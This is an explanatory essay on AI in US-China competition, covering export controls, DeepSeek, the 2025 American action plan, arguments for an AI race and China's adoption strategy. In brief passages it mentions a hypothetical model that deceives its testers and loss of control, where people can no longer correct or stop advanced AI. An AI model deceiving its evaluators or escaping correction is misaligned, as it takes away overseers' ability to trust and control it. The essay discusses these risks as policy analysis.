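# Artificial Intelligence in Great-Power Competition: The Race for Technological Supremacy and the Choices of Middle Powers

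## What makes AI a strategic technology

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the engineering of computer systems that do things people ordinarily need intelligence to do, such as writing software, translating a document or spotting a tank in a satellite photograph. Today's systems mostly learn these skills from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Over the past decade, governments have come to see AI as a source of military and economic power. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, and politicians and journalists often describe the two countries as racing for supremacy. Other countries have to adapt to their lead, including the middle powers, which have real influence in world affairs but lack the means to match the United States or China in frontier AI. Some middle powers want "sovereign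 AI", meaning AI they can build, run or at least keep using without another state's permission.

### What "strategic" means

A strategic technology is one that a state believes will change its power relative to other states, and therefore promotes, protects or denies to rivals. This definition depends on what states believe, and governments have sometimes formed that belief badly. In 1990 the United States set up a panel to decide which technologies were "critical". According to *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020), the panel gave no criteria and left the matter to 13 people from government and industry. Around the same time, the Pentagon nearly lost its only source of a rayon fibre essential to missiles and rockets. The supplier was a clothing company struggling against foreign competition, and lists drawn up around advanced weapons missed such cases.

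Ding and Dafoe propose a rough formula instead:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is a technology's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or harm to the country that the firm or military branch making the decision doesn't take into account, so that left alone it will do too little or too much. Nationalization is the degree to which that benefit or harm stays with one nation at the expense of others. Because the three terms are multiplied, a low score on any one of them lowers a technology's strategic value. Machine guns matter in war, but they score low on externality because an army can get them without the head of government's attention. Basic medical research has huge externalities but scores low on nationalization, since its benefits also reach rivals.

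A state can treat an asset as strategic for several reasons. Aircraft engines are strategic because experience in making them accumulates. The leading firms have decades of it, and Chinese firms have struggled to catch up even with state support. Railways were strategic in the nineteenth century because they raised productivity across the American economy, with gains far beyond what the railway companies could collect in fares. Nitrates became strategic in the First World War because Germany needed them for explosives, Chile was the main supplier, and the British navy blocked shipments.

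All three logics apply to AI to some degree. Ding and Dafoe thought the railway logic mattered most because they saw AI as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, is useful across most of the economy and gains its effect through many later adaptations. They expected its effective spread to take decades, but they were extrapolating from earlier technologies in 2020, and AI has changed a great deal since. They also complained that the nitrate logic, the fear of being cut off from supplies, was getting a disproportionate share of the attention, chiefly because of chips, and this is still true.

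### Three meanings of "race"

American politicians use the word "race" for different contests. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", and Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to "outrace them in innovation".

An arms race is a competition in weapons. With AI, these include drones that pick their own targets and tools for breaking into an enemy's networks. The race has no natural end, since each side only wants to be ahead of the other. It is also hard to tell who is ahead, whereas in earlier arms races, as the think tank CEPA points out, anyone could count battleships or missiles. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, add that new weapons tend to spread to every state able to build them. On their account, the only lasting way to win would be to use a temporary advantage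 to conquer or permanently disable the rival.

If the AI race has an end point, it is usually taken to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Some place it further off, at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly all fields. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that such a system might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of fieldmice.

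The first country to reach AGI could win the contest outright if AI speeds up AI research. An AI that is good at AI research helps to build a better one, which does still better research, and so on, in a process called an intelligence explosion. If this loop runs fast enough, a lead of a few months could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the work of AI coding agents. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the loop would accelerate out of control, because returns to research usually diminish and because chips, factories and electricity would limit its speed. Without a fast loop, AGI would be an impressive milestone, but the contest would continue after it.

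It is also unclear who is in that race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the actual race to AGI is between companies, most of them headquartered in the United States.

Economic competition is open-ended and can have many winners, as it does in cars or medicines. Success depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy, a government or a military. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) contrasts a sprint to AGI with a "diffusion marathon". Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* makes finer distinctions, with four types of contest, but similarly concludes that several countries can do well at once and that how widely industries adopt AI matters more than whose model leads a benchmark at any given time.

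The White House's 2025 action plan combines all three senses. It likens the contest to the space race and promises "broad economic and military benefits" to whoever has the largest AI ecosystem. The AI contest, however, has no goal as definite as reaching the Moon.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke them to respond. Suppose a country builds a missile shield purely to protect itself. Its neighbour can no longer rely on its own missiles to deter an attack, so it builds more. The first country sees the build-up and strengthens its shield. Both now have more reason to expect a conflict that neither wanted.

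Governments find it hard to judge how advanced a rival's AI is. From the outside, a data centre looks much the same whether the models inside it are designing drugs or planning cyberattacks. Rendall and colleagues stress that AI is hard to count in the way that planes and missiles are counted, and that tests of what a model can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can therefore look at the same evidence and each conclude that it is ahead, or that it is about to fall behind. The second conclusion leads to racing, which means speeding up development at the expense of caution because a rival might get there first, even if that rival isn't trying to.

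### What AI is made of, and why states reach for the chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) identify three technical inputs to AI models in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Data is the material a model learns from, algorithms are the procedures by which it learns, and compute is the computing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run it. Building and running models also takes skilled people and a great deal of electricity. A data centre of the type that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, probably had a power capacity above 100 megawatts.

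These inputs differ greatly in how easily a government can find out what a rival has or stop the rival from having it. Sastry and colleagues used their own judgement, not measurements, to grade the inputs and the finished model as follows.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Possible to withhold | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
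| Measurable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Chips are easier to control than algorithms, mostly for physical reasons. Thousands of chips in one building draw power and give off heat, which makes them easier to detect, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres of the GPT-4 class existed in 2023. A chip can do only one user's work at a time, and whoever holds it can disconnect everyone else. Once an algorithm is public, however, anyone can copy it. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

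AI also depends on a chip supply chain dominated by a few companies. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. Nvidia, an American company, had more than 90% of the market for designing the graphics processors used in data centres. A government with power over one or two of these companies can keep a rival from buying their products at all. It usually does this through export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods, software or services to certain countries or users.

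Chip counts, however, measure what goes into AI and are a poor measure of what comes out. A trained model is a file, and running one copy takes relatively little hardware. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run and adapt them. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities at low cost through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. A state that guards its chips closely may therefore still see rivals acquire the abilities of its models.

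### From 2017 to early 2025

On July 20, 2017, China's State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan calls AI "a strategic technology that will lead in the future" in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). It aimed for China to be in step with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan acknowledged that China still lagged developed countries, including in high-end chips. It justified the effort partly on the grounds that the major developed countries were already treating AI as a way to strengthen their competitiveness and security.

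Six weeks later the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told a meeting of students that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". Headlines such as Meyer's *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017) repeated the remark, and people still quote it as proof that a race was under way. The rest of what he said received less attention. The Associated Press, in *Putin* (2017), reported him adding that a monopoly would be "strongly undesirable" and that Russia would share its know-how. His comments are weak evidence of a strategy, since he made them in a talk to students at the start of the school year.

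The American controls of October 7, 2022 required licences for advanced AI chips bound for China, for items destined for Chinese supercomputers, and for much of the equipment China would need to make such chips. Chinese-owned factories producing advanced chips (for logic chips, the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer) faced a "presumption of denial". The rules also restricted the help that American citizens could give such factories without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gave mainly military reasons. It said China used these chips for weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions and autonomous systems, as well as for human rights abuses. One official also cited China's wish to be a world leader in AI by 2030 as a reason for the controls.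 Chinese planners had defended that goal five years earlier by pointing to foreign governments. This is a clear example of the security dilemma, though the American military concerns may well have been sound on their own.

The idea that the AI race has a finish line gained official backing in Washington on November 19, 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report, which all 12 commissioners approved, recommended first a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb. It recommended that Congress fund multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the defence secretary give AI supplies a national priority rating. The Commission's definition of AGI is too inconsistent to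 mark a clear finish line. It covers systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, but then requires them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is much closer to superintelligence. A journalist writing in The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence behind the proposal "threadbare" the same day, and two years later Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

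Two months after the Commission reported, the Chinese company DeepSeek upset the assumption that AI leadership depends entirely on having the best chips. It had published a model, V3, in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a training run that took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, a famous figure that excludes salaries and the price of buying the cluster. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released the first prominent model of that kind only four months earlier.

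Investors took $592.7 billion off Nvidia's market value on Monday, January 27, as Carew, Cooper and Banerjee reported in *DeepSeek sparks global AI selloff, Nvidia losses about $593 billion of value*. They feared that demand for Nvidia's best chips would fall if cheaper, less capable ones were good enough, according to Fortune (2025). The investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. R1 showed that a lead in chips did not guarantee a long lead in models, but not that chips had stopped mattering, since DeepSeek had still used more than two thousand of them, all of an American design.

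### Four positions

This history has produced four positions on what to do. The first is that the United States should stay ahead at the frontier and deny China the means to catch up. The second is that the country that adopts AI fastest and most widely will gain the most, even if the technology was invented elsewhere. The third is that countries should refuse to race, because racing brings on the dangers it is supposed to prevent. The fourth accepts that the rivalry will continue and seeks to stabilise it through deterrence and agreement. These positions differ on whether anyone can hold a lead in AI, whether a lead yields military superiority, and whether competition weakens safety, at worst to the point of loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. Someone who believes that a lead can be held and yields military superiority, and that competition does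 not weaken safety, has good reason to favour the first position. If leads last only months, the case for adoption is stronger. The choice is hardest if the answer to all three questions is yes, because a lead would then bring military superiority but competing for it would weaken safety.

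## The case for winning the race

The United States government holds that the country must lead the world in AI and stay ahead of China. Many people outside government agree. Some of them want an ordinary technological edge, like the one American companies have long had in software, while others expect AI to give the leading country a decisive strategic advantage and think the contest could be over within a few years.

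### The 2025 action plan

On January 23, 2025, three days after returning to office, President Donald Trump ordered his staff to write a plan for keeping America dominant in AI. They took 180 days, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The White House plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), has "Winning the Race" on its cover. Its signatories were Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser.

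Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio write that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain economic and military benefits. They expect three changes at the same time: an industrial revolution in materials, medicines and energy, an information revolution in education and media, and a renaissance in which AI deciphers ancient scrolls and advances mathematics. Eight months earlier, Carchidi and Soliman (2024) had complained in *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race* that the United States had no explicit conception of AI supremacy. The plan does not supply one, and it does not mention AGI. The largest ecosystem could mean the most computing power, the most users or the most revenue, and a country could lead on one of these without leading on the others.

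The first of the plan's three pillars is innovation, which mostly means clearing obstacles for private companies. Agencies would look for rules that hinder AI and repeal them. The Federal Trade Commission would review its past investigations and orders for anything that burdens the industry. States with "burdensome" AI laws would lose federal AI money, though they could still pass "prudent" ones. The government would buy language models only from developers who kept them free of "top-down ideological bias". Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio also wanted the world to build on American open-weight models, but they let developers decide whether to publish their models.

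In a passage on innovation, the three officials write that the bottleneck today is "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations and in fields such as healthcare, and not necessarily the supply of models. They want American industry to develop a "try-first" culture. The American plan for winning the race therefore already contains much of the case for adoption.

The second pillar is infrastructure. The officials point out that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s, while China has rapidly built out its grid. They proposed lighter environmental review for data centres, federal land to build them on, and measures to stop power stations from closing early.

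The third pillar, diplomacy and security, promotes some exports and restricts others. The United States would sell its "full AI technology stack", including chips, models and applications, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. Turning these customers away would be "an unforced error", since they would buy from rivals instead. The United States would also tighten export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking parts, and put pressure on allies that supplied the restricted goods.

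The plan treats safety mainly as a condition for using AI in serious work. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio concede that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced an output, which makes models hard to rely on when lives are at stake. They call for research into the inner workings of models and for government tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. One reason they give for the tests is that, because America leads, the dangers in its models give early warning of what its adversaries will soon have.

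### What followed the plan

Trump signed three executive orders that July, covering data-centre permits, exports of the full AI stack, and what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls "woke AI" in government. The Genesis Mission followed on November 24, 2025. It joins 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories to speed up science with AI. TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative* reports that the order creating the mission describes the country as being in a "decisive" race.

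In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The aim, in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was to spare companies "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". The earlier action plan had left the states some room.

By the middle of 2026, fear of AI-assisted hacking had pushed the administration towards some oversight. Trump postponed a White House ceremony because of concerns about one version of the policy, then signed another less than two weeks later, as O'Brien reported in *Trump killed his own AI order* (2026). Under an earlier draft, the government would have requested 90 days of access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).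 The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), reduced this to no more than 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify, and developers then choose whether to provide access to them. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

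Trump also says in the order that America leads because its industry has enormous talent and because "we refuse to stifle this innovation" with regulation. The second reason is doubtful, since American companies were already ahead under President Biden, whose rules Trump accuses of holding them back.

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term has the same legal meaning, Stanciuc explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), though Kratsios has 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. So when the government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* announces a race for "Super Intelligence" and adds "We intend to win it", it is referring to the same race as in 2025, not necessarily one to build machines far more capable than people. A smaller change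 in wording may matter more. The plan promised the winner "economic and military benefits", but the version on *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan* promises "economic and security benefits".

On the same day, the White House presented a voluntary accord with industry, signed by Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. It asks companies to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside evaluator, and give oversight to an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), but breaking it carries no legal penalty. Vice President JD Vance praised the approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them,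 Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Its job is to coordinate federal work so that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as Trump wrote in a post quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

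### A decisive advantage or an ordinary edge

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for expecting a decisive advantage in his long June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He started from two trends. The computing power used to train the best models was growing about tenfold every two years, and so was the efficiency of their algorithms, for a combined gain of about tenfold every year. If the trends held, he thought it plausible that by 2027 models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher.

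The next step was an intelligence explosion, in which a company could run millions of copies of such a model to develop better AI and might fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one year or less. Aschenbrenner compared the military consequences to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition destroyed a large Iraqi army with weapons a generation or more ahead. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could make a war just as lopsided. It might even allow the leader to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

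He therefore argued that laboratories should guard their research like military secrets, because China could otherwise steal it and wipe out the lead. He also wanted companies to build the largest data centres in the United States or allied democracies. He predicted that the government would take charge of AGI development by about 2027 or 2028. Once America was clearly ahead, he argued, it should offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting limits.

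Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a similar programme, a Manhattan Project for AGI. The Trump administration has instead left development to private companies and asked them for voluntary safeguards, so the government project that Aschenbrenner predicted has not appeared.

The milder version of the case does not depend on an intelligence explosion. It holds that the United States would gain from every year it is ahead, and that a year behind would hurt it, but it could recover. The fullest statement of this view is *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* (2026), published by American Global Strategies, a consultancy that Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien co-founded. The paper describes the race as "a marathon, not a sprint" and measures success by how many governments and firms around the world choose American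 AI. The action plan also takes this milder view.

Both versions rest on much the same argument:

1. AI will multiply economic and military power.
2. Early leads compound, because AI speeds up AI research.
3. Whoever leads sets the terms for everyone else.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than an American one.
5. Therefore the United States should lead.

Those who expect a decisive advantage lean heavily on compounding. Those who want an ordinary edge can drop it and still have a case.

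### AI multiplies power

The most widely held premise is that winning the AI race is important. When the action plan came out, outside observers generally told The Hill that the administration was not overstating that importance. A commission of the Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, calls AI "the defining technology of this era" and considers the harm from failing to lead as great as the opportunity.

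American Global Strategies argues that AI raises output per worker and, with robots, could make it profitable to bring back factories that left for countries with lower wages. It adds that in war, a commander who can combine data from satellites and sensors faster than the enemy can also act faster, and that intelligence agencies can use AI to search intercepts and financial records for patterns that analysts would miss. Believers in AGI expect even more. Foreign Affairs' *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now* likens AGI to "millions of brilliant minds working tirelessly", available for both science and national security.

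Sceptics reply that economic gains go to the countries that use a technology well, whoever invented it, and that armies often fail to turn good technology into victories. People who want to win the race mostly accept this and want to both invent the technology and use it well. American Global Strategies calls for pursuing innovation and worldwide adoption at the same time, and the action plan told the Pentagon to automate its workflows as fast as it can.

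The consultancy's own examples suggest that AI can strengthen a country's enemies even while that country leads the race. The consultancy worries most about cheap, mass-produced drones, which AI makes more dangerous and which small groups as well as states can now buy. It judges American forces "unacceptably vulnerable" to them.

### Early leads compound

Aschenbrenner states this premise most strongly, but more cautious writers also take the possibility seriously. In *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal notes that many leaders of the top laboratories expect superintelligence within three to five years if models keep improving with scale, though other researchers are more sceptical. He thinks the countries behind may never catch up if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves and if building them still takes huge amounts of energy, chips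 and money.

Segal is writing there about middle powers such as India and Japan. He counts China as one of the two leaders, so his argument mainly shows that two countries could pull away from the rest. For the United States to beat China, something must also keep China from running the same loop. The obstacle usually proposed is a shortage of compute. Brookings, another think tank, puts the planned 2026 spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, while Alibaba planned just over $53 billion across three years. Brookings agrees that the United States would have a decisive advantage if computing power and the race to AGI were all that counted.

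Arbel and Tokson argue that diminishing returns, or shortages of chips and electricity, could slow the loop. Aschenbrenner had already granted that computing power for experiments would be the main constraint, but he expected automated researchers to choose better experiments and waste fewer. He may be right, but he was guessing about systems that did not yet exist.

Copying also threatens the premise. DeepSeek's R1 showed that American ideas can reach Chinese developers within months. Aschenbrenner proposed secrecy in response. The action plan similarly calls for security agencies to help companies protect their work, and the June 2026 order includes a promise to defend American intellectual property from theft. Secrecy can prevent the theft of files, but it is less effective against a capable rival who learns that something is possible and then works out how to do it.

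### The leader sets the terms

Standards can give a country influence that outlasts its technical lead. A government that runs its hospitals, banks and ministries on one country's chips, cloud services and models will find it expensive to switch. It will also tend to adopt that country's technical rules, and may have to worry about being cut off. American Global Strategies fears that China will use its Digital Silk Road, a programme of digital projects abroad, to tie developing countries to Chinese standards. It expects China to have a complete set of AI products to export "within a few years", and says there are "years, not decades" left to prevent this.

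The best model may not be the most widely used. Chinese companies give away open-weight models, and the consultancy admits that these are gaining ground on cost and accessibility, though they are still behind in capability. It replies that America must also compete on price and quantity. The action plan proposes full-stack exports and American open-weight models. Both responses are sensible, but they shift the argument from leading at the frontier to selling abroad.

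Segal raises a different difficulty, that American companies rather than the American government may set the terms. Private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, against about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Companies could set safety standards before governments do, or cut a weaker state off from their models in a dispute over tax. The American government has trouble with them too. After Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal still wants the United States to keep its lead, but he thinks this requires steady relations with the companies. Bullying them, in his view, would slow innovation and make foreign customers trust American technology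 less.

### A Chinese lead would be worse

At a Hudson Institute event in June 2026, Senator Jim Banks called AI "a moral race for our country" as well as an economic and military one, and Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cast America as the superhero and China as the supervillain. Quaggin reported both remarks in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026). Two days before the event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the biggest risk of AI was China getting ahead.

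The more detailed argument is about how the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI. According to American Global Strategies, a consultancy, the party uses it to track citizens' movements, communications and online behaviour, and would export both the tools and the model of government behind them. The consultancy also cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American infrastructure, as a use of AI. This example is weak and much less well documented than the surveillance, because the agencies that exposed the campaign in 2023 said the hackers relied largely on ordinary administrative tools.

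Brookings questions whether China is in the same contest, noting that some Chinese companies talk about AGI but that China is pursuing a different approach to AI. Supporters of the race answer that Beijing wants dominance, whatever it calls the goal. The Washington Examiner opinion article *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as "a geopolitical race for control", which leaves America "no option but to advance as quickly as possible". Even if that reading of Beijing is correct, a rival's ambition alone does not show that maximum speed is the best response.

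The comparison also assumes that the Americans who held the lead would not abuse it. Segal warns that laboratories with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. A similar worry was one reason Aschenbrenner wanted the project under government control, checked by courts, elections and the military chain of command. The Trump administration has chosen lighter checks than he wanted.

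### Therefore lead

The heads of two leading laboratories have argued for an American or democratic lead while also making room for safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the chip supply chain, build AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then use AI to achieve military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that joined. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in the *Washington Post* in July 2024 that the world's only options were a democratic version of AI or an authoritarian one. Both men run companies that stand to gain from such policies, which is a reason to check their arguments but does not refute them.

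A lead gives developers time to fix safety problems. A developer that finds its new model deceives testers can stop and fix it if the nearest rival is two years behind, but with a rival two months behind, it has to choose between fixing the model and keeping its lead. Aschenbrenner made the same point, and expected to need months of the lead for safety work during the intelligence explosion. Critics answer that the effort to get ahead makes developers less cautious, when the lead is supposed to let them be more cautious. Supporters reply that rivals would race anyway, so American restraint would only give the lead to someone less careful.

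People who agree that America should lead still disagree about whether to slow China down. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that export controls on chips could decide whether the world would have one AI superpower or two. American Global Strategies wants controls only at a few key points, and thinks controls on general-purpose AI "may already have outlived their usefulness". It expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to have a significant presence in the Chinese market, so it treats selling to China as part of winning. Amodei thinks selling China the best chips would give up the lead. They disagree because they have different ideas of victory: someone who expects a short, decisive contest has every reason to deny a rival the chips, while someone who expects decades of competition will worry more about losing customers.

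The argument also has a gap between its last two steps. If a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one, the United States should prefer winning to losing, but it doesn't follow that winning is better than rough parity or an agreement by both countries to slow down. Altman's claim that there is no third option would close the gap, but he offered little argument for it. Aschenbrenner gave a better answer. He argued that China would have little reason to accept limits while it might still win, so the United States would have to be clearly ahead before it could negotiate them. This depends on the United States being able to build and keep a lead that large, and on China waiting while it does.

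## China's strategy of adoption and self-reliance

Since 2017, China's leaders have aimed to make their country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In their published plans, though, they write far more about getting AI into factories, clinics and government offices than about building the most capable model. They also want Chinese chips to replace foreign ones, Chinese companies to publish open-weight models, and developing countries to use Chinese AI. They have domestic and commercial reasons for these goals, but achieving them would also weaken American pressure.

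### AI Plus

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, told every province and ministry to spread AI through the economy. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) names six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The council wants smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It wants China to have become a "smart society" by 2035.

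The State Council does not specify whether these percentages refer to people, companies or devices. Its examples of smart devices include cars, phones, home appliances and wearables, so someone who buys a new phone with an AI assistant might well count. China could therefore reach 70% without much change in how people work. The targets probably matter most as a signal to officials about what their superiors want.

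In January 2026, ministries responded with instructions for manufacturing, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. They plan to select 1,000 benchmark companies. They also want three to five general-purpose models in deep use across manufacturing, plus specialised models for every industrial sector.

The State Council's list of uses for AI is long and often mundane. The council wants AI to help breed crops, run farm machinery, diagnose patients, teach children and care for the elderly, and it wants agents to take on jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. It promises test sites, government purchasing and more tolerance for failed experiments. Under "governance" it lists paperwork and disaster relief, but also policing and monitoring online information. The adoption programme therefore includes some of the surveillance that American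 supporters of the AI race cite as a reason to win it.

China has good domestic reasons for this emphasis. In its *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translated by EUCLERA, the government admits that demand is weak and that jobs and incomes are under pressure. The State Council believes China's strengths are its abundant data, complete range of industries and many places to try out AI. Adoption also suits a country under export controls, since a factory that uses AI to check welds can gain a lot from a model slightly behind the world's best.

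Chinese regulators can move quickly, which helps adoption. In a forum of specialists, DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang pointed out that driverless taxis had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities, while American authorities had allowed commercial services in only six. Chinese regulators had set up trial zones and worked out liability and insurance rules as they went. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy, noted in the same forum that far more Chinese than American research breakthroughs come from state-run universities and institutes, which are often poor at turning them into products. The five-year plan tries to fix this by giving companies more say over state research, but Murphy thinks the repeated calls to do so are a sign that the problem is getting worse.

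By the government's count, China's core AI industry has already passed its target for 2030. The 2017 plan aimed for more than 1 trillion yuan, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) puts the figure for 2025 at over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion), with more than 6,200 companies. These figures measure the companies that sell AI, however, and are weak evidence of whether their customers benefit from it.

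Adoption also cannot remove China's need for chips. Every AI agent in an office or factory uses computing power for each task, so China will need more chips as it approaches 90% adoption.

### Replacing foreign chips

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026, is the first since the American chip controls of 2022. Martin Chorzempa, an economist in the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the 2021 plan. The planners promise "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in a group of technologies that starts with integrated circuits and includes machine tools and basic software. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) found that many researchers noticed an air of confidence in the new plan. The researcher Meicen Sun recalled in it that Chinese science planners in 2021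 were mostly worried about falling too far behind the United States.

Replacing Nvidia takes more than a good chip, because developers have written their programs for Nvidia's software and would have to rewrite and retest much of that work to use another company's chips. Chinese planners therefore want an "independent, controllable" system of hardware and software, in which the companies that make models, chips, cloud services and applications adapt their products to one another.

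The government encourages this mostly with money. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, described the incentives in the DigiChina forum:

- The finance ministry has proposed that officials who compare bids treat Chinese products as though they cost 20% less.
- Some data centres that use Chinese AI processors have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half.
- Companies that want large public contracts now need, in practice, to run on Chinese hardware.

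Companies had started to adjust before the plan was final. The model developer Zhipu tuned its models for chips from Huawei and Cambricon, and Alibaba has shipped hundreds of thousands of AI chips of its own design. Sun worries that the subsidies may be steering everyone towards hardware that turns out to be a poor choice.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China pointed out that the plan also aims to waste fewer of the chips China already has. She argued that making better chips is now an engineering problem that the state can do little more to speed up. But it can route work to idle data centres and stop local governments from building unneeded ones. It can also move companies from their own servers to shared cloud services, where the same chip can serve many customers. She cited a state-backed think tank's figures for the rate of cloud use, which were about 28% in China and roughly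 60% in the United States.

These policies are meant to reduce what Washington can withhold from China. Critics of export controls often say the controls created China's drive for self-reliance, while supporters reply that China wanted its own chips anyway. Both claims have some merit. China's ambitions in high technology go back decades, but Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes that the 2021 plan treated chips as one part of ordinary industrial upgrading. The new plan is much more explicit about breaking bottlenecks and controlling critical technologies. The controls seem to have made an existing goal more urgent, and Chinese companies that would once have bought from Nvidia now have a reason to help achieve it.

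### Giving models away

Chinese officials usually speak of "open source" AI, though most of the models they mean are more precisely called open-weight, because their developers do not publish everything used to make them. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets people use, change and sell it with almost no conditions.

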